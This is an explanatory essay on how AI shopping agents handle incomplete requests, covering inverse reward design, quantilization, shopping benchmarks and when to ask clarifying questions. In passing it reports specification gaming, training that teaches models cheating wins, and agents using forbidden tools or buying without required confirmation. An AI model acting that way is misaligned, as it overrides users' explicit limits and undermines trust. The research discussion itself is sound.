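If a goal always leaves something out, an agent could treat it as incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such omissions are fundamental to delegated work, not just the result of poor engineering. Human agents cope because they are naturally reluctant to do things their community considers wrong. A robot needs another way to notice gaps in its instructions.

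*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. When the robot later meets lava, it may go straight across if it follows its goal literally.

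The method starts from the assumption that Alice chose a goal that works well in the setting she had in mind. In simplified form, the probability that she would state a particular goal, given what she really wants, is proportional to

exp(β × V).

V measures how well the robot would behave in Alice's test setting if it followed the stated goal, judged by what she really wants. β reflects how skilled the robot assumes she is at writing goals. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which real goals could have led her to write the stated one.

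Alice's test maps had no lava, so she would have stated the same goal whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her silence. It considers both possibilities and chooses the path with the best worst-case outcome, which goes around the lava. This is the same kind of inference as in Grice's account of conversation, a comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make.

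Similarly, suppose the shopper who asked for the "best value" duck was picturing a shelf of rubber ducks, each sold singly. With that shelf in mind, someone who would hate to own 500 ducklings and someone who would be delighted by them would both ask for the lowest price per duck, so the request doesn't help the agent tell them apart. If the agent thought the two shoppers equally likely before the request, it still should. A cautious agent therefore buys the rubber duck, because the second shopper would only miss a bargain, while buying the ducklings would leave the first with 500 unwanted birds and an extra $1,994 to pay.

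Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world, where the training map had only dirt and grass and the test map was 5% lava. Their robot avoided lava far better than one that took its goal literally, even without a sensor that identified lava. Both robots did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrain types. The literal robot did worse because the software could misclassify lava as the target, and the other did worse because the sorting made it harder to work out which real goals fitted the stated one.

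Caution can also rule out good outcomes. A robot that avoids everything its designer did not foresee will avoid lava, but also an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious purchasing agent might order a single duck for a hotel manager with 500 bathrooms. The method also fails if the list of possible goals leaves out the real one. If the list omits the possibility that a shopper objects to live animals, the agent cannot guard against ordering them. The method is harder to apply to shopping because nobody recorded the shelf that the shopper was picturing, whereas Alice's test maps are on record.

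The idea has since been applied beyond the grid world. Russell's later work, as Quanta Magazine describes it, starts from machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, applied a simpler version to language models by telling them to treat the user's instruction as evidence. On software and research tasks with incomplete instructions, this raised scores by 16 to 34 points compared with telling the models to treat the instruction as complete. The models still scored well below what they achieved with full instructions.

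### Choosing as ordinary shoppers do

Quantilization limits how far an agent's choices can stray from what people ordinarily do, without trying to work out the real goal. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the method. The agent starts with a base distribution, which describes how likely an ordinary person is to make each choice. It ranks the choices by how well they meet the stated goal, keeps a top share such as the best 1%, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how common it is.

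Suppose one shopper in a million would respond to the duck request by ordering 500 live ducks. That order ranks first on price per duck, so an agent that always takes the best score will place it every time. An agent that samples from the top 1% of ordinary choices will place it with probability at most one in ten thousand, because the order makes up one millionth of all choices and the agent samples from one hundredth of them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the general rule that an agent sampling from the top share q of a base distribution makes a given choice with probability at most D/q, where D is that choice's probability in the base distribution.

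| How the agent chooses | Chance of ordering 500 live ducks |
|---|---|
| Copies an ordinary shopper | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Samples from the top 10% | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Samples from the top 1% | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Always takes the best score | Certain, if the order ranks first |

The same rule limits the expected cost. If a mistaken order costs $2,000 and happens once in a million requests, the average cost is a fifth of a cent per request. Sampling from the top 1% raises this to 20 cents at most, whether or not the agent recognizes that ordering live birds is a mistake. But a service that handled ten million such requests could still send out up to 1,000 crates of ducklings.

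The guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, which someone has to choose. The one-in-a-million figure applies to people who want a duck for the bath. If a developer used everyone who orders ducks online, the distribution would include poultry farmers, who buy 500 ducklings on purpose. If one order in a thousand were of this kind, sampling from the top 1% could produce such an order one time in ten.

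MIRI acknowledges this dependence and adds that quantilizers do badly when decisions are repeated. If an agent samples from the top 1% at two successive steps, each step can make a choice up to 100 times as likely as it would be for a human shopper. A pair of choices that one shopper in a million would make could come up one time in a hundred. Buying something online usually takes more than two steps, so an agent would be safer applying the method once to the whole order rather than at each step.

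The guarantee also depends on the direction in which the agent's score is wrong. Carey shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when factors missing from the stated goal can make a choice much worse than it looks, but can make it better only by a limited amount. A suspiciously cheap lot of ducks probably fits this description. If the missing benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying people still gives a guarantee.

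Carey's experiments give the method mixed support. In three simulated tasks, he compared quantilizers with agents that maximised a flawed score and agents that copied human play. The maximisers exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than they did. But in two of the tasks, a car-driving problem and a pinball game, copying people worked somewhat better than quantilizing. In the third, which involved a hopping robot, a quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% clearly beat imitation.

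Language models make the method easier to approximate because a model trained on human writing can generate choices that resemble ordinary ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing several samples from such a model and keeping the best. With one sample, the agent is about as capable and as safe as a random good person, and more samples make it more capable but riskier. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls a similar shortcut almost as good as the original. If an agent drafts 100 orders and takes the one with the lowest price per duck, the one-in-a-million order again has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them.

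This procedure, known as best-of-N sampling, still fails when the score is wrong and N is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to fix the score by making its estimates more pessimistic, rather than by keeping choices close to the model's usual ones. It tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. A shopping agent would need to treat unusually good bargains with similar caution.

### Whether language models still misread requests

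The theory behind the duck order may seem to belong to a time when researchers imagined AI as blindly maximising a formula. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is guided only by its score, and Alice's robot had no information about lava. A language model already has background knowledge of bath toys, poultry and household budgets. If someone described the order for 500 live ducklings to a current model and asked whether it was what the shopper wanted, the model would almost certainly answer no.

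The objection is right about the bird. Language models plainly supply much of the unstated context of a request, though recent tests suggest that they do so unreliably. Raghavan and Schneier overstate the opposite view when they say that AI cannot yet grasp this context.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, based on things people do with an iPhone, in which the user left out something important. In one task, the user says "Delete old documents to free up space". An agent that frees as much space as possible will delete the largest old files, including any that have no backup. The duck catalogue example has the same problem, with unit price in place of disk space. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

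That figure exaggerates how often models fail in daily use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, and developers have since released stronger models. But the test shows that the models could miss requirements that two human experts had confirmed were discoverable and widely shared.

Liu and colleagues found a larger gap in October 2026. They built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the project's files, records or experiments. The user's first instruction covered at most two of the five, and often none. In one task, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that the first attempt has usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice.

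The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received the partial instruction instead of the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol lost the least. Making the models plan first did not close the gap. Most failures occurred because the models did not use the available evidence. They fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it, never opened the record that would have settled the matter, or ignored evidence in the output of their own test runs.

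These tasks were harder than the duck request because the simulated users did not know all the requirements themselves. But the tasks show that general knowledge is not enough. A model can have learned that people rarely want to pay twice and still fail to check whether this customer has already paid.

A model may understand a request and still fail to act on that understanding. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. If the reward counts completion but leaves out users' unstated wishes, the omitted-variable argument applies to the training, even when the request is clear. Schneier on Security notes that such training accidentally teaches some models that cheating can win. It also mentions research in which AI systems under pressure used tools that their instructions had forbidden. Misreading can't explain that result, because the rule was explicit.

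Pressure of this kind could easily arise in a shop. Suppose the rubber duck is out of stock, two other sellers have rejected the card, and the only ducks that can arrive by Saturday are live. Buying the ducklings would technically complete the task, whereas stopping would leave it unfinished. An agent might still buy them even if it could correctly explain what the shopper wanted. No recorded purchase closely matches this scenario. The nearest cases are the agent that kept trying to buy guacamole against instructions and Operator's purchase of eggs without the required confirmation, but neither establishes that pressure was the cause.

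Liu and colleagues' results also count somewhat against this explanation. Their models did much better once they had the full instruction, which suggests that they mainly struggled to work out what the task required, rather than ignoring requirements they already knew. Both failures probably occur, but there is better evidence that agents miss requirements than that they understand them and set them aside.

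The software around the model can also cause an extreme order by blindly maximising one measure. A model may correctly decide on rubber ducks, then pass the choice to a search tool that sorts by unit price and ignores what the ducks are for. If the top result is a carton of 500 rubber ducks at $1 each, the model has to check the quantity to catch the mistake. "The best value in rubber ducks" is therefore a riskier request than "a duck for the bath", even though it specifies the kind of duck.

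## Why shoppers cannot simply say everything they want

Agents do much better with a full instruction. Such an instruction would still need some interpretation, as Searle argued every request does, but it could list everything a helpful neighbour would want to know before going to the shop. Four obstacles make it difficult for shoppers to write one.

A shopper may know a requirement but not mention it. For example, a shopper whose grandchild is coming on Saturday may be thinking about the bath and leave out the date.

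Other requirements are hard to express in the catalogue's terms. Someone whose last rubber duck went mouldy inside wants one that won't, but may not know that sellers call such a duck "sealed" or "hole-free".

A shopper may also change a requirement after seeing the products. Someone who asked for a plain yellow duck may find one dressed as a pirate and want that instead.

Finally, the shopper may not have formed a preference yet. Some rubber ducks tip over in the water, while others have a weighted base that keeps them upright. A shopper who has never thought about this cannot tell the agent which kind they prefer.

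The agent could recover the missing date by asking "When do you need it?", but if it asked "Do you want a weighted base?", the shopper would probably guess, because they first need to know what the base is for.

### Needs the shopper does not volunteer

In November 2026, Visa (2026) published the results of a test built around unstated needs, in which agents failed nearly half the time. Visa gave 22 AI models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 990 runs. Roberts reports that the shopper was another AI agent, which volunteered only some of the needs on its list.

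In one task, the customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with an outside supplier. Through conversation, the agent has to find out the customer's budget and other needs, such as gaming features and support for the HDR10+ video format for family videos. Roberts adds that shoppers could also need a 30-day return window. An agent passed only if it uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product met the requirements.

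The models passed 57.2% of the runs. A Gemini model from Google and a model from Meta tied for the best score, 82.2%. A Claude model came third with 76%, an OpenAI model came sixth with 64%, and the worst model passed 28.9%. A model that passed a task once often failed it on another attempt, and models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the agent still bought something. Some of these purchases may have suited the shopper, because Visa also counted a run as failed if the agent bought something without uncovering every requirement. This rule prevents lucky guesses from counting as skill, but it means the failure rate probably overstates how many shoppers would have been unhappy with the purchase.

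The scoring rule also makes another of Visa's findings harder to interpret. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Some gap was bound to appear because a model that missed a need automatically failed the run, so the gap does not by itself show that better conversations lead to better purchases. The comparison by price is easier to interpret. The five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%.

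In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026), who work at the online marketplace Shopee, traced failures to where the agent could have found each requirement. They built 662 tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. Tasks average about ten requirements. Roughly 60% are in the shopper's request, 20% are in a stored profile that the agent must open, and 20% are details the agent can learn only by asking about the right subject. The agent can take up to 100 steps and must recommend exactly one product.

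The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 57.1% of the tasks. A product other than the intended one counts as a success only if it meets every requirement, so GPT-5.4 succeeded in 47.0% of the tasks even though it met 81.0% of the requirements.

All seven models did better on requirements stated in the request than on those found elsewhere. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model opened the profile, so they often had the information but did not use it. Persuading shoppers to fill in a detailed profile would therefore help less than one might expect.

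Asking more questions made little difference to how many of the requirements that only a question could reveal were met. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the shopper questions in at most a fifth of its tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in every task. Yet Claude met 68.6% of these requirements, almost as many as GPT-5.4. Presumably a product that fits the rest of the request often happens to meet them too.

### Wishes that do not match the catalogue

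Some requirements in the request were implicit. For example, a shopper might say that a duck has to sit in a soap dish and leave the agent to work out its maximum length. The seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy on requests with at most one implicit requirement and 27.2% on those with three or more. Adding plainly stated requirements did not cause a similar drop, so Du and colleagues' results suggest that agents can handle a long list of requirements but struggle to translate a shopper's description into the terms a seller uses.

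Other wishes have no matching field in the catalogue. A listing rarely shows whether a duck goes mouldy after a month, though a customer's review might. The models did worst on requirements that depended on reviews, meeting between 33.7% and 67.4% of them. Du and colleagues examined 104 failures in which the model had retrieved some review text for the product it recommended. The text supported the requirement in only 28 of these, so the models were mostly failing to find the evidence rather than misreading it.

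A shopper who asks for "good value" also leaves the agent to decide which facts matter. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who built a simulated shopping environment called Tool-Lab. Eight language models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information, such as price or package weight, separately. Wadi and Ma varied the wording of the goal and whether each request carried a simulated $10 charge. They counted how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

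| Goal given to the model | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When information was free, the vague wording lowered the models' performance by only five percentage points. When the models had to pay for information, the drop grew to 54 points, largely because those with the vague goal often did not check the package weight, which they needed to compare unit prices.

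The 29% does not necessarily mean the models chose badly. Few shoppers would pay $10 to find out which packet of coffee is slightly cheaper per gram, so a model trying to save money overall had good reason to inspect less. The specific goal identified which saving to look for, and most models paid to find it. The charge was artificial, but real agents also use time and computing power to open each page, so a shopper who asks vaguely may get a less thorough search without knowing it.

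### Wishes that change during the conversation

Even a complete request can go out of date while the agent works on it. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 1,200 shopping scenarios and 3.28 million products from a large online marketplace. In one scenario, a customer with a small flat asks for "something useful for my kitchen". They later reveal how little space there is, reject an appliance as too large, change the budget and ask for a set of compatible items.

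A language model, Kimi-K2.6, played the customers. It followed a plan for when to reveal or revise a requirement, and it could leave if the conversation went badly. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each session reached a purchase decision that the customer could act on. GPT-5 had the highest success rate among the existing systems, at 71%. An agent that Yang and colleagues designed to keep an explicit record of the customer's current requirements reached 82%.

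The systems were better at answering the latest message than at managing the whole session. On a scale from 0 to 2, seven general language models averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions but only 0.67 for updating requirements when the customer changed them. Good questions are of little use if the agent orders the yellow duck after the shopper has switched to the pirate one. In sessions that customers left early, the agent had usually asked reasonable questions, and the clarification score was 1.25, compared with 1.43 in other sessions. But the score for keeping track of what the customer had said was only 0.23, compared with 0.98 in the others.

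In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) made the changes harder to detect. Their September 2026 benchmark, Drift-Bench++, starts with a faulty request. The fault may be in the user's stated intention, the assumptions behind it, its details or its wording. The user may also change their mind during the conversation without saying so, sometimes because of a question the agent asked. For instance, asking which colour the duck should be might lead a shopper who wanted yellow to reconsider.

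The users also have limited patience. Each question uses up some of it and each rejected proposal uses up more, until the agent has to act on what it knows. In a simulated online shop, an agent that never asked questions succeeded in 52.5% of tasks. The best agent that asked questions succeeded in 58.0%, but one published method of asking succeeded in only 45.6%.

Asking helped much more in a set of retail tasks where the agent's actions changed the shop's records. Success rose from 49.9% without questions to 71.6% for the best agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to misunderstandings having greater consequences in these tasks.

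Many successes in the online shop still involved some luck. An agent that simply asked questions when it was unsure succeeded in 54.8% of the tasks, but only 19.2% of the tasks were successes in which it had first found out everything the user wanted. A shopper who receives the right product therefore can't conclude that the agent understood the request.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that shoppers often form their preferences during the conversation, as they learn what there is to choose from. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where they can walk safely. Most tests of shopping agents instead treat the shopper as an expert who could state every preference if asked, so the agent only has to retrieve preferences that already exist.

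Saracay and her co-authors at Stanford use a classification from economics that sorts a product's features by what a person needs in order to judge them.

- **Search features**, such as price or size, need no further information. A direct question is enough.
- **Experience features** are ones that people judge by looking at examples. A shopper may be unable to describe the face a rubber duck should have, but will know it on seeing a few.
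- **Credence features** require technical knowledge. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, two fabrics, until somebody explains the difference.

To check whether real people fit this scheme, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. Each participant received ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material, and could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants could go on to state a preference in 85% of cases where they asked for examples and 75% of cases where they asked for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent cannot work from a fixed list of features that need explaining.

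These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any written answer counted as a preference. A participant who had just read about necklines might write "V-neck" to be helpful and forget it a minute later.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop, which covers clothes, films and books. Each simulated user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The user starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that the target satisfies, on average about 4 out of 37 in the clothing tasks. The user becomes aware of another preference only when the agent mentions the relevant feature in a way that suits it. For example, an explanation can reveal a preference about a credence feature, but a question cannot. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five items, and the user chooses one based on the preferences formed so far. The pair succeeds if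 the user chooses the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when given every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with the simulated users. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three categories, and none helped users form more than 54% of their preferences. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

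The models mostly asked questions and showed products, and none volunteered technical explanations. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. When models showed products, they tended to describe features the user already knew about.

Saracay and colleagues raised one model's success rate from 36% to 46% by replacing its product descriptions with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. But a real shopper might not read such a list, and would probably prefer an agent that picked out the two or three features most likely to matter.

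Users who had formed few preferences also chose badly from good recommendations. In the clothing tasks, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the user picked it only 56% of the time. This is a problem for any system that relies on shoppers to catch the agent's mistakes, because someone who has never heard of weighted bases will not notice that the duck on the approval screen lacks one.

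If people construct preferences as they shop, the agent's choice of examples could change what a person wants, and no single item would be the right answer. CoShop avoids this problem by fixing the target in advance, so the simulated user gradually discovers existing preferences instead of forming new ones. It counts every other item as a failure, even if the real customer would have liked it just as much. The 27.6% figure therefore measures how often the conversation led to one particular item, and it probably underestimates how often a shopper would end up satisfied.

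### When the request is complete

These results give a rough idea of how much failure would remain if shoppers could state everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed about 6% of targets when it was given full preferences, and the models in Tool-Lab missed the lowest unit price 6% of the time when the goal was specific and information was free. Both tasks were simple searches with one right answer.

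Two weaker models failed for more mechanical reasons, which a more detailed request would not have fixed. Given the shopper's full preferences, GPT-4.1-mini found 86% of the target clothes but only 17% of the films and books, because in nearly half of those runs it kept searching past its limit and never finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 98% of the clothes, but on films and books it ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs.

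Agents also respond to things the shopper didn't mention. They have become better at picking a product that is clearly the best, but they still favour certain positions in a list, and those positions differ between models. They tend to avoid listings marked as sponsored and prefer those the shopping site endorses. A seller can win more orders from agents by adjusting a product's description to match likely requests.

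An agent's bias toward the first result doesn't matter to the shopper if two sellers offer the same $6 duck on the same terms. It does harm when a worse duck is listed first. Few shoppers would think to prevent this by adding "ignore the order of the results" to their request.

### Whether simulated shoppers resemble real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated shoppers. The tests also define success differently, so a higher score on one test doesn't mean its agents were better.

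| Test | Who plays the shopper | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | An AI agent with a list of needs | Every need uncovered and the right decision | 82.2% |
| Du and colleagues | A script with fixed answers | The target, or a product that meets every requirement | 57.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model with a profile and a plan | A purchase decision the customer can act on | 82% |
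| Zhang and colleagues, online shop | A program that decides what to reveal, with a language model to word it | A result that fits the user's current intent | 58.0% |
| Saracay and colleagues, clothes | A language model limited to the preferences formed so far | The user picks the target | 56% |

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compares how people and language models playing customers shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The simulated customers added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but their choices differed from people's. They also explored the shop more broadly and gave more uniformly positive accounts of the experience, often praising how well Rufus organised its recommendations. A test that relied on their opinions would probably make an assistant look better than it is.

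Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated users five decision-making styles, such as avoidant and spontaneous, and independent judges identified the style from the messages much more often than they would by chance. This shows that the styles are distinct, but not that real avoidant people shop this way. In *RealWorldShop*, people reviewed 150 sessions and mostly agreed with the automatic judge's scores. This supports the scoring, but it also doesn't show that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

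Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from 16,596 conversations with a deployed agent over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between the request and the user's intent. These sessions took more tool calls, and people rated them lower. The platform was not specifically for shopping, so the figure does not measure how often purchases go wrong, but it shows that the faults seen in the benchmark also occur among real users.

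Simulated shoppers differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A simulated shopper has a definite list of needs and answers questions about it, whereas a real one may be vague, distracted or wrong. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their users are unrealistically easy to work with, because they form a preference after a single explanation and never forget it. But real shoppers also compromise. Someone who wanted a yellow duck may be happy with an orange one, which a strict test would count as a failure.

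### Learning from past purchases

An agent could avoid many questions by learning what a shopper likes from past purchases and complaints. Past purchases also show what the shopper already owns, and knowing this might have prevented the duplicate snowboard purchase in Anthropic's experiment.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. Before acting, it looks for a relevant entry and, if it finds none, asks the user. It then acts, and if the user objects, it corrects the memory. In their example, the agent learns that a user named Kate likes Coke. It later brings her one when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. On another day it brings her tea, but she now prefers coffee.

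The example contains two kinds of error. At first the agent knows that it has no information about Kate's tastes, so it can ask. Later it is confidently wrong, and it doesn't ask because its memory already has an answer. Liang and her co-authors prove that an agent needs both questions and corrections to deal with these errors. Their bound on the expected number of mistakes over T tasks grows in proportion to

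K + γT × m^(−k).

K is the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ is the share of tasks in which the agent lacks the information to choose reliably. In each of those tasks the agent asks k questions, and each answer divides the remaining chance of a mistake by m. Suppose a shopper makes 200 purchases, 10% of which are unclear, and their tastes change four times. If the agent asks two questions about each unclear purchase and m is 4, the formula gives 4 + 20/16, or about five mistakes, leaving aside a constant factor. Without corrections, mistakes after a change of taste would keep accumulating for as long as the shopper used the agent.

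The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right choice. Kate says she wants tea, but a shopper who returns a duck may not say why. The agent then has to guess whether the problem was the duck's size, colour or late arrival. Some shoppers will keep a cheap duck they dislike and say nothing. Corrections also come after the mistake, which matters much more when the agent has ordered 500 ducklings than when it has ordered a glass of Coke.

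When a shopper buys a kind of product for the first time, the agent has little to learn from, even if the shopper has used the agent for years. A long record of grocery orders contains almost no information about which bath toys someone would want. In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues gave two models the users' earlier purchases or ratings, and both models did worse on average than they did without them. This is surprising, because the benchmark used the same histories to decide which features each user would find easy to judge. The result may be due more to those two models, which were fairly weak, than to purchase records in general.

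Gifts are difficult for a different reason. The agent may know the grandparent's tastes very well, but the duck is for the grandchild. Like Kate's sleepiness, the recipient is part of the context, and an agent that misses this and applies the usual preferences will confidently make the wrong choice. Later, if the purchase record shows a rubber duck but not who it was for, the agent may wrongly conclude that the grandparent likes bath toys.

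Changes in taste are hardest to detect when past purchases followed a strong pattern. After ten orders of yellow ducks, an agent can reasonably expect an eleventh and has little reason to ask, but the shopper's grandchild may have outgrown ducks. An agent that correctly predicts what the shopper would like still needs permission to buy it.

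## When a clarifying question is worth asking

When an agent has no record of the shopper's tastes, or its record may be out of date, it can either ask or guess. Asking takes some of the shopper's time on every request, while guessing usually does no harm but occasionally leads to a serious mistake. Decision theorists have compared such options since the 1960s by calculating the value of information, which is how much getting an answer first is likely to improve the outcome of a decision.

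### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

Suppose an agent has picked a purchase, and the probability that it has understood the shopper correctly is p. A wrong purchase loses L, which covers the money the shopper can't recover and the trouble of putting things right. A question costs c, the value of the shopper's time and attention, and the answer settles the matter. If the agent buys without asking, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, it loses c and makes no mistake. It should therefore ask when

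(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose an agent is 97% sure of its choice (p = 0.97) and asking a question costs $0.50 (c). If a mistake costs $8, the expected loss from buying without asking is 0.03 × $8, or $0.24, so the agent should buy. If a mistake costs $2,000, the expected loss is $60, so the agent should ask. The two options break even when a mistake costs c / (1 − p), or $16.67. With a $2,000 mistake at stake, the agent should skip the question only if it is at least 99.975% sure, which means being wrong no more than once in 4,000 such orders.

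L depends on what the agent is about to buy, so the same ambiguous word can warrant a question for one purchase and not for another. An agent that takes "duck" to mean a toy and is about to order one for $6 risks about $8, including $2 for the inconvenience, so it should go ahead. If it takes the word to mean a bird and is about to order 500 ducklings, it risks $2,000 and should ask first, even if it is just as sure of its interpretation.

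A simpler design has the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. With a level of 95%, an agent that is 97% sure would order both the toy and the ducklings without a word. With a level of 99%, it would ask about both, and waste the shopper's time over a $6 toy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed levels for ignoring the stakes in this way, and propose a method that takes them into account. Their agent has the language model list what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. It drafts a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts the replies, and estimates how good its best choice would be after each reply. The value of a question is then

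(average value of the best choice after the answer) − (value of the best choice now).

The agent asks the question whose benefit most outweighs the burden of asking it. If no question's benefit outweighs its burden, the agent acts without asking. The duck rule above is the special case in which the answer always reveals the right purchase.

The subtraction also shows that a question is worthless if every answer leads to the same purchase. Suppose the agent has found a suitable rubber duck for $6 and asks whether the shopper's limit is $10 or $20. The answer gives the agent new information, but it buys the same duck either way. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, illustrate the point with a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The request leaves open what the family is eating and what wood the table is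 made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more.

A shopper's answer may prevent only a share r of the mistakes, in which case the agent should ask when r × (1 − p) × L is greater than c. A shopper who has never thought about weighted bases will guess, so r is close to zero and the question isn't worth asking, even if the agent is very unsure. A question that seems useless can still lead to a useful one. "Is it for a child?" may not change the choice of duck, but a yes makes it worth asking whether the child is young enough to swallow small parts. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss this.

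Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test the agent had to guess an animal, for 1 point, or diagnose a disease from a real patient's messages, for 10 points. The penalty for each question was the same in both. Their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence level had stopped. They also tested the method in WebShop, a simulated online shop often used in research, with shortened requests such as "buy a t-shirt". The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of test conditions. It did worse when the penalty for questions was very high. At the highest penalty in the guessing test, an agent that asked nothing scored 0, while theirs asked too much and scored −0.96.

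The rule also fits Zhang and colleagues' results with users of limited patience. Asking helped much more in retail tasks, where mistakes had greater consequences, than in their online shop. In airline bookings, the third setting, success rose from 46.6% without questions to 59.5% for the best agent. In all three settings, asking helped more when the request contained more faults, as one would expect if p was falling.

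The cost of a question, c, may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they acknowledge is a simplification. At $0.50 each, seven questions, one for each blank on the order form, would cost $3.50, more than half the price of the rubber duck. A question also costs more if the shopper is asleep and the duck sells out before morning. Answering some questions would reveal things the shopper would prefer to keep private, so Dong and colleagues recommend that users be free to decline.

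### How an agent estimates its own doubt

To apply the rule, an agent needs an estimate of p. Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the models' internal probabilities, and running a model many times to compare its answers is slow. The practical alternative is to have the model give a confidence score. But a single score is hard to interpret. It may be low because the page shows 40 similar ducks, which more searching could resolve, or because it's unclear whether the shopper wants a toy, which only the shopper can answer.

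Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent score the two doubts separately. At each step of a task, it does the following:

1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It scores its doubt about the request and explains the score. A score of 0 means that the request settles every detail. A score of 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one detail on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing.
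3. It chooses its next action. If the score is 0.5 or more, that action has to be a request for clarification.
4. It scores its confidence in the action, from 0 to 1, and explains that score too.

The scores and explanations stay in the agent's history, so later steps can use them. The agent judges the request before it chooses an action, which is important because an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen.

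Matsnev tested this on 100 WebShop tasks. In half of them, he cut the request down to the product type and price limit, removing details such as colour and material. If the agent asked about a shortened request, it received the full version. He compared the method with two others that each used a single confidence score. One of these methods also kept past scores in the agent's history. The table gives the results for five models. F1 combines the first two columns into one score between 0 and 1.

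| Model | Shortened requests it asked about | Share of its questions that concerned shortened requests | F1 | Best F1 with a single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Separate scores beat a single score for every model, but only GLM-4.7 did better than an agent that asked about every request would. Such an agent would catch all the shortened requests, but half its questions would be unnecessary, giving it an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete requests more often than about shortened ones, possibly because longer requests contain more details that could trigger a question.

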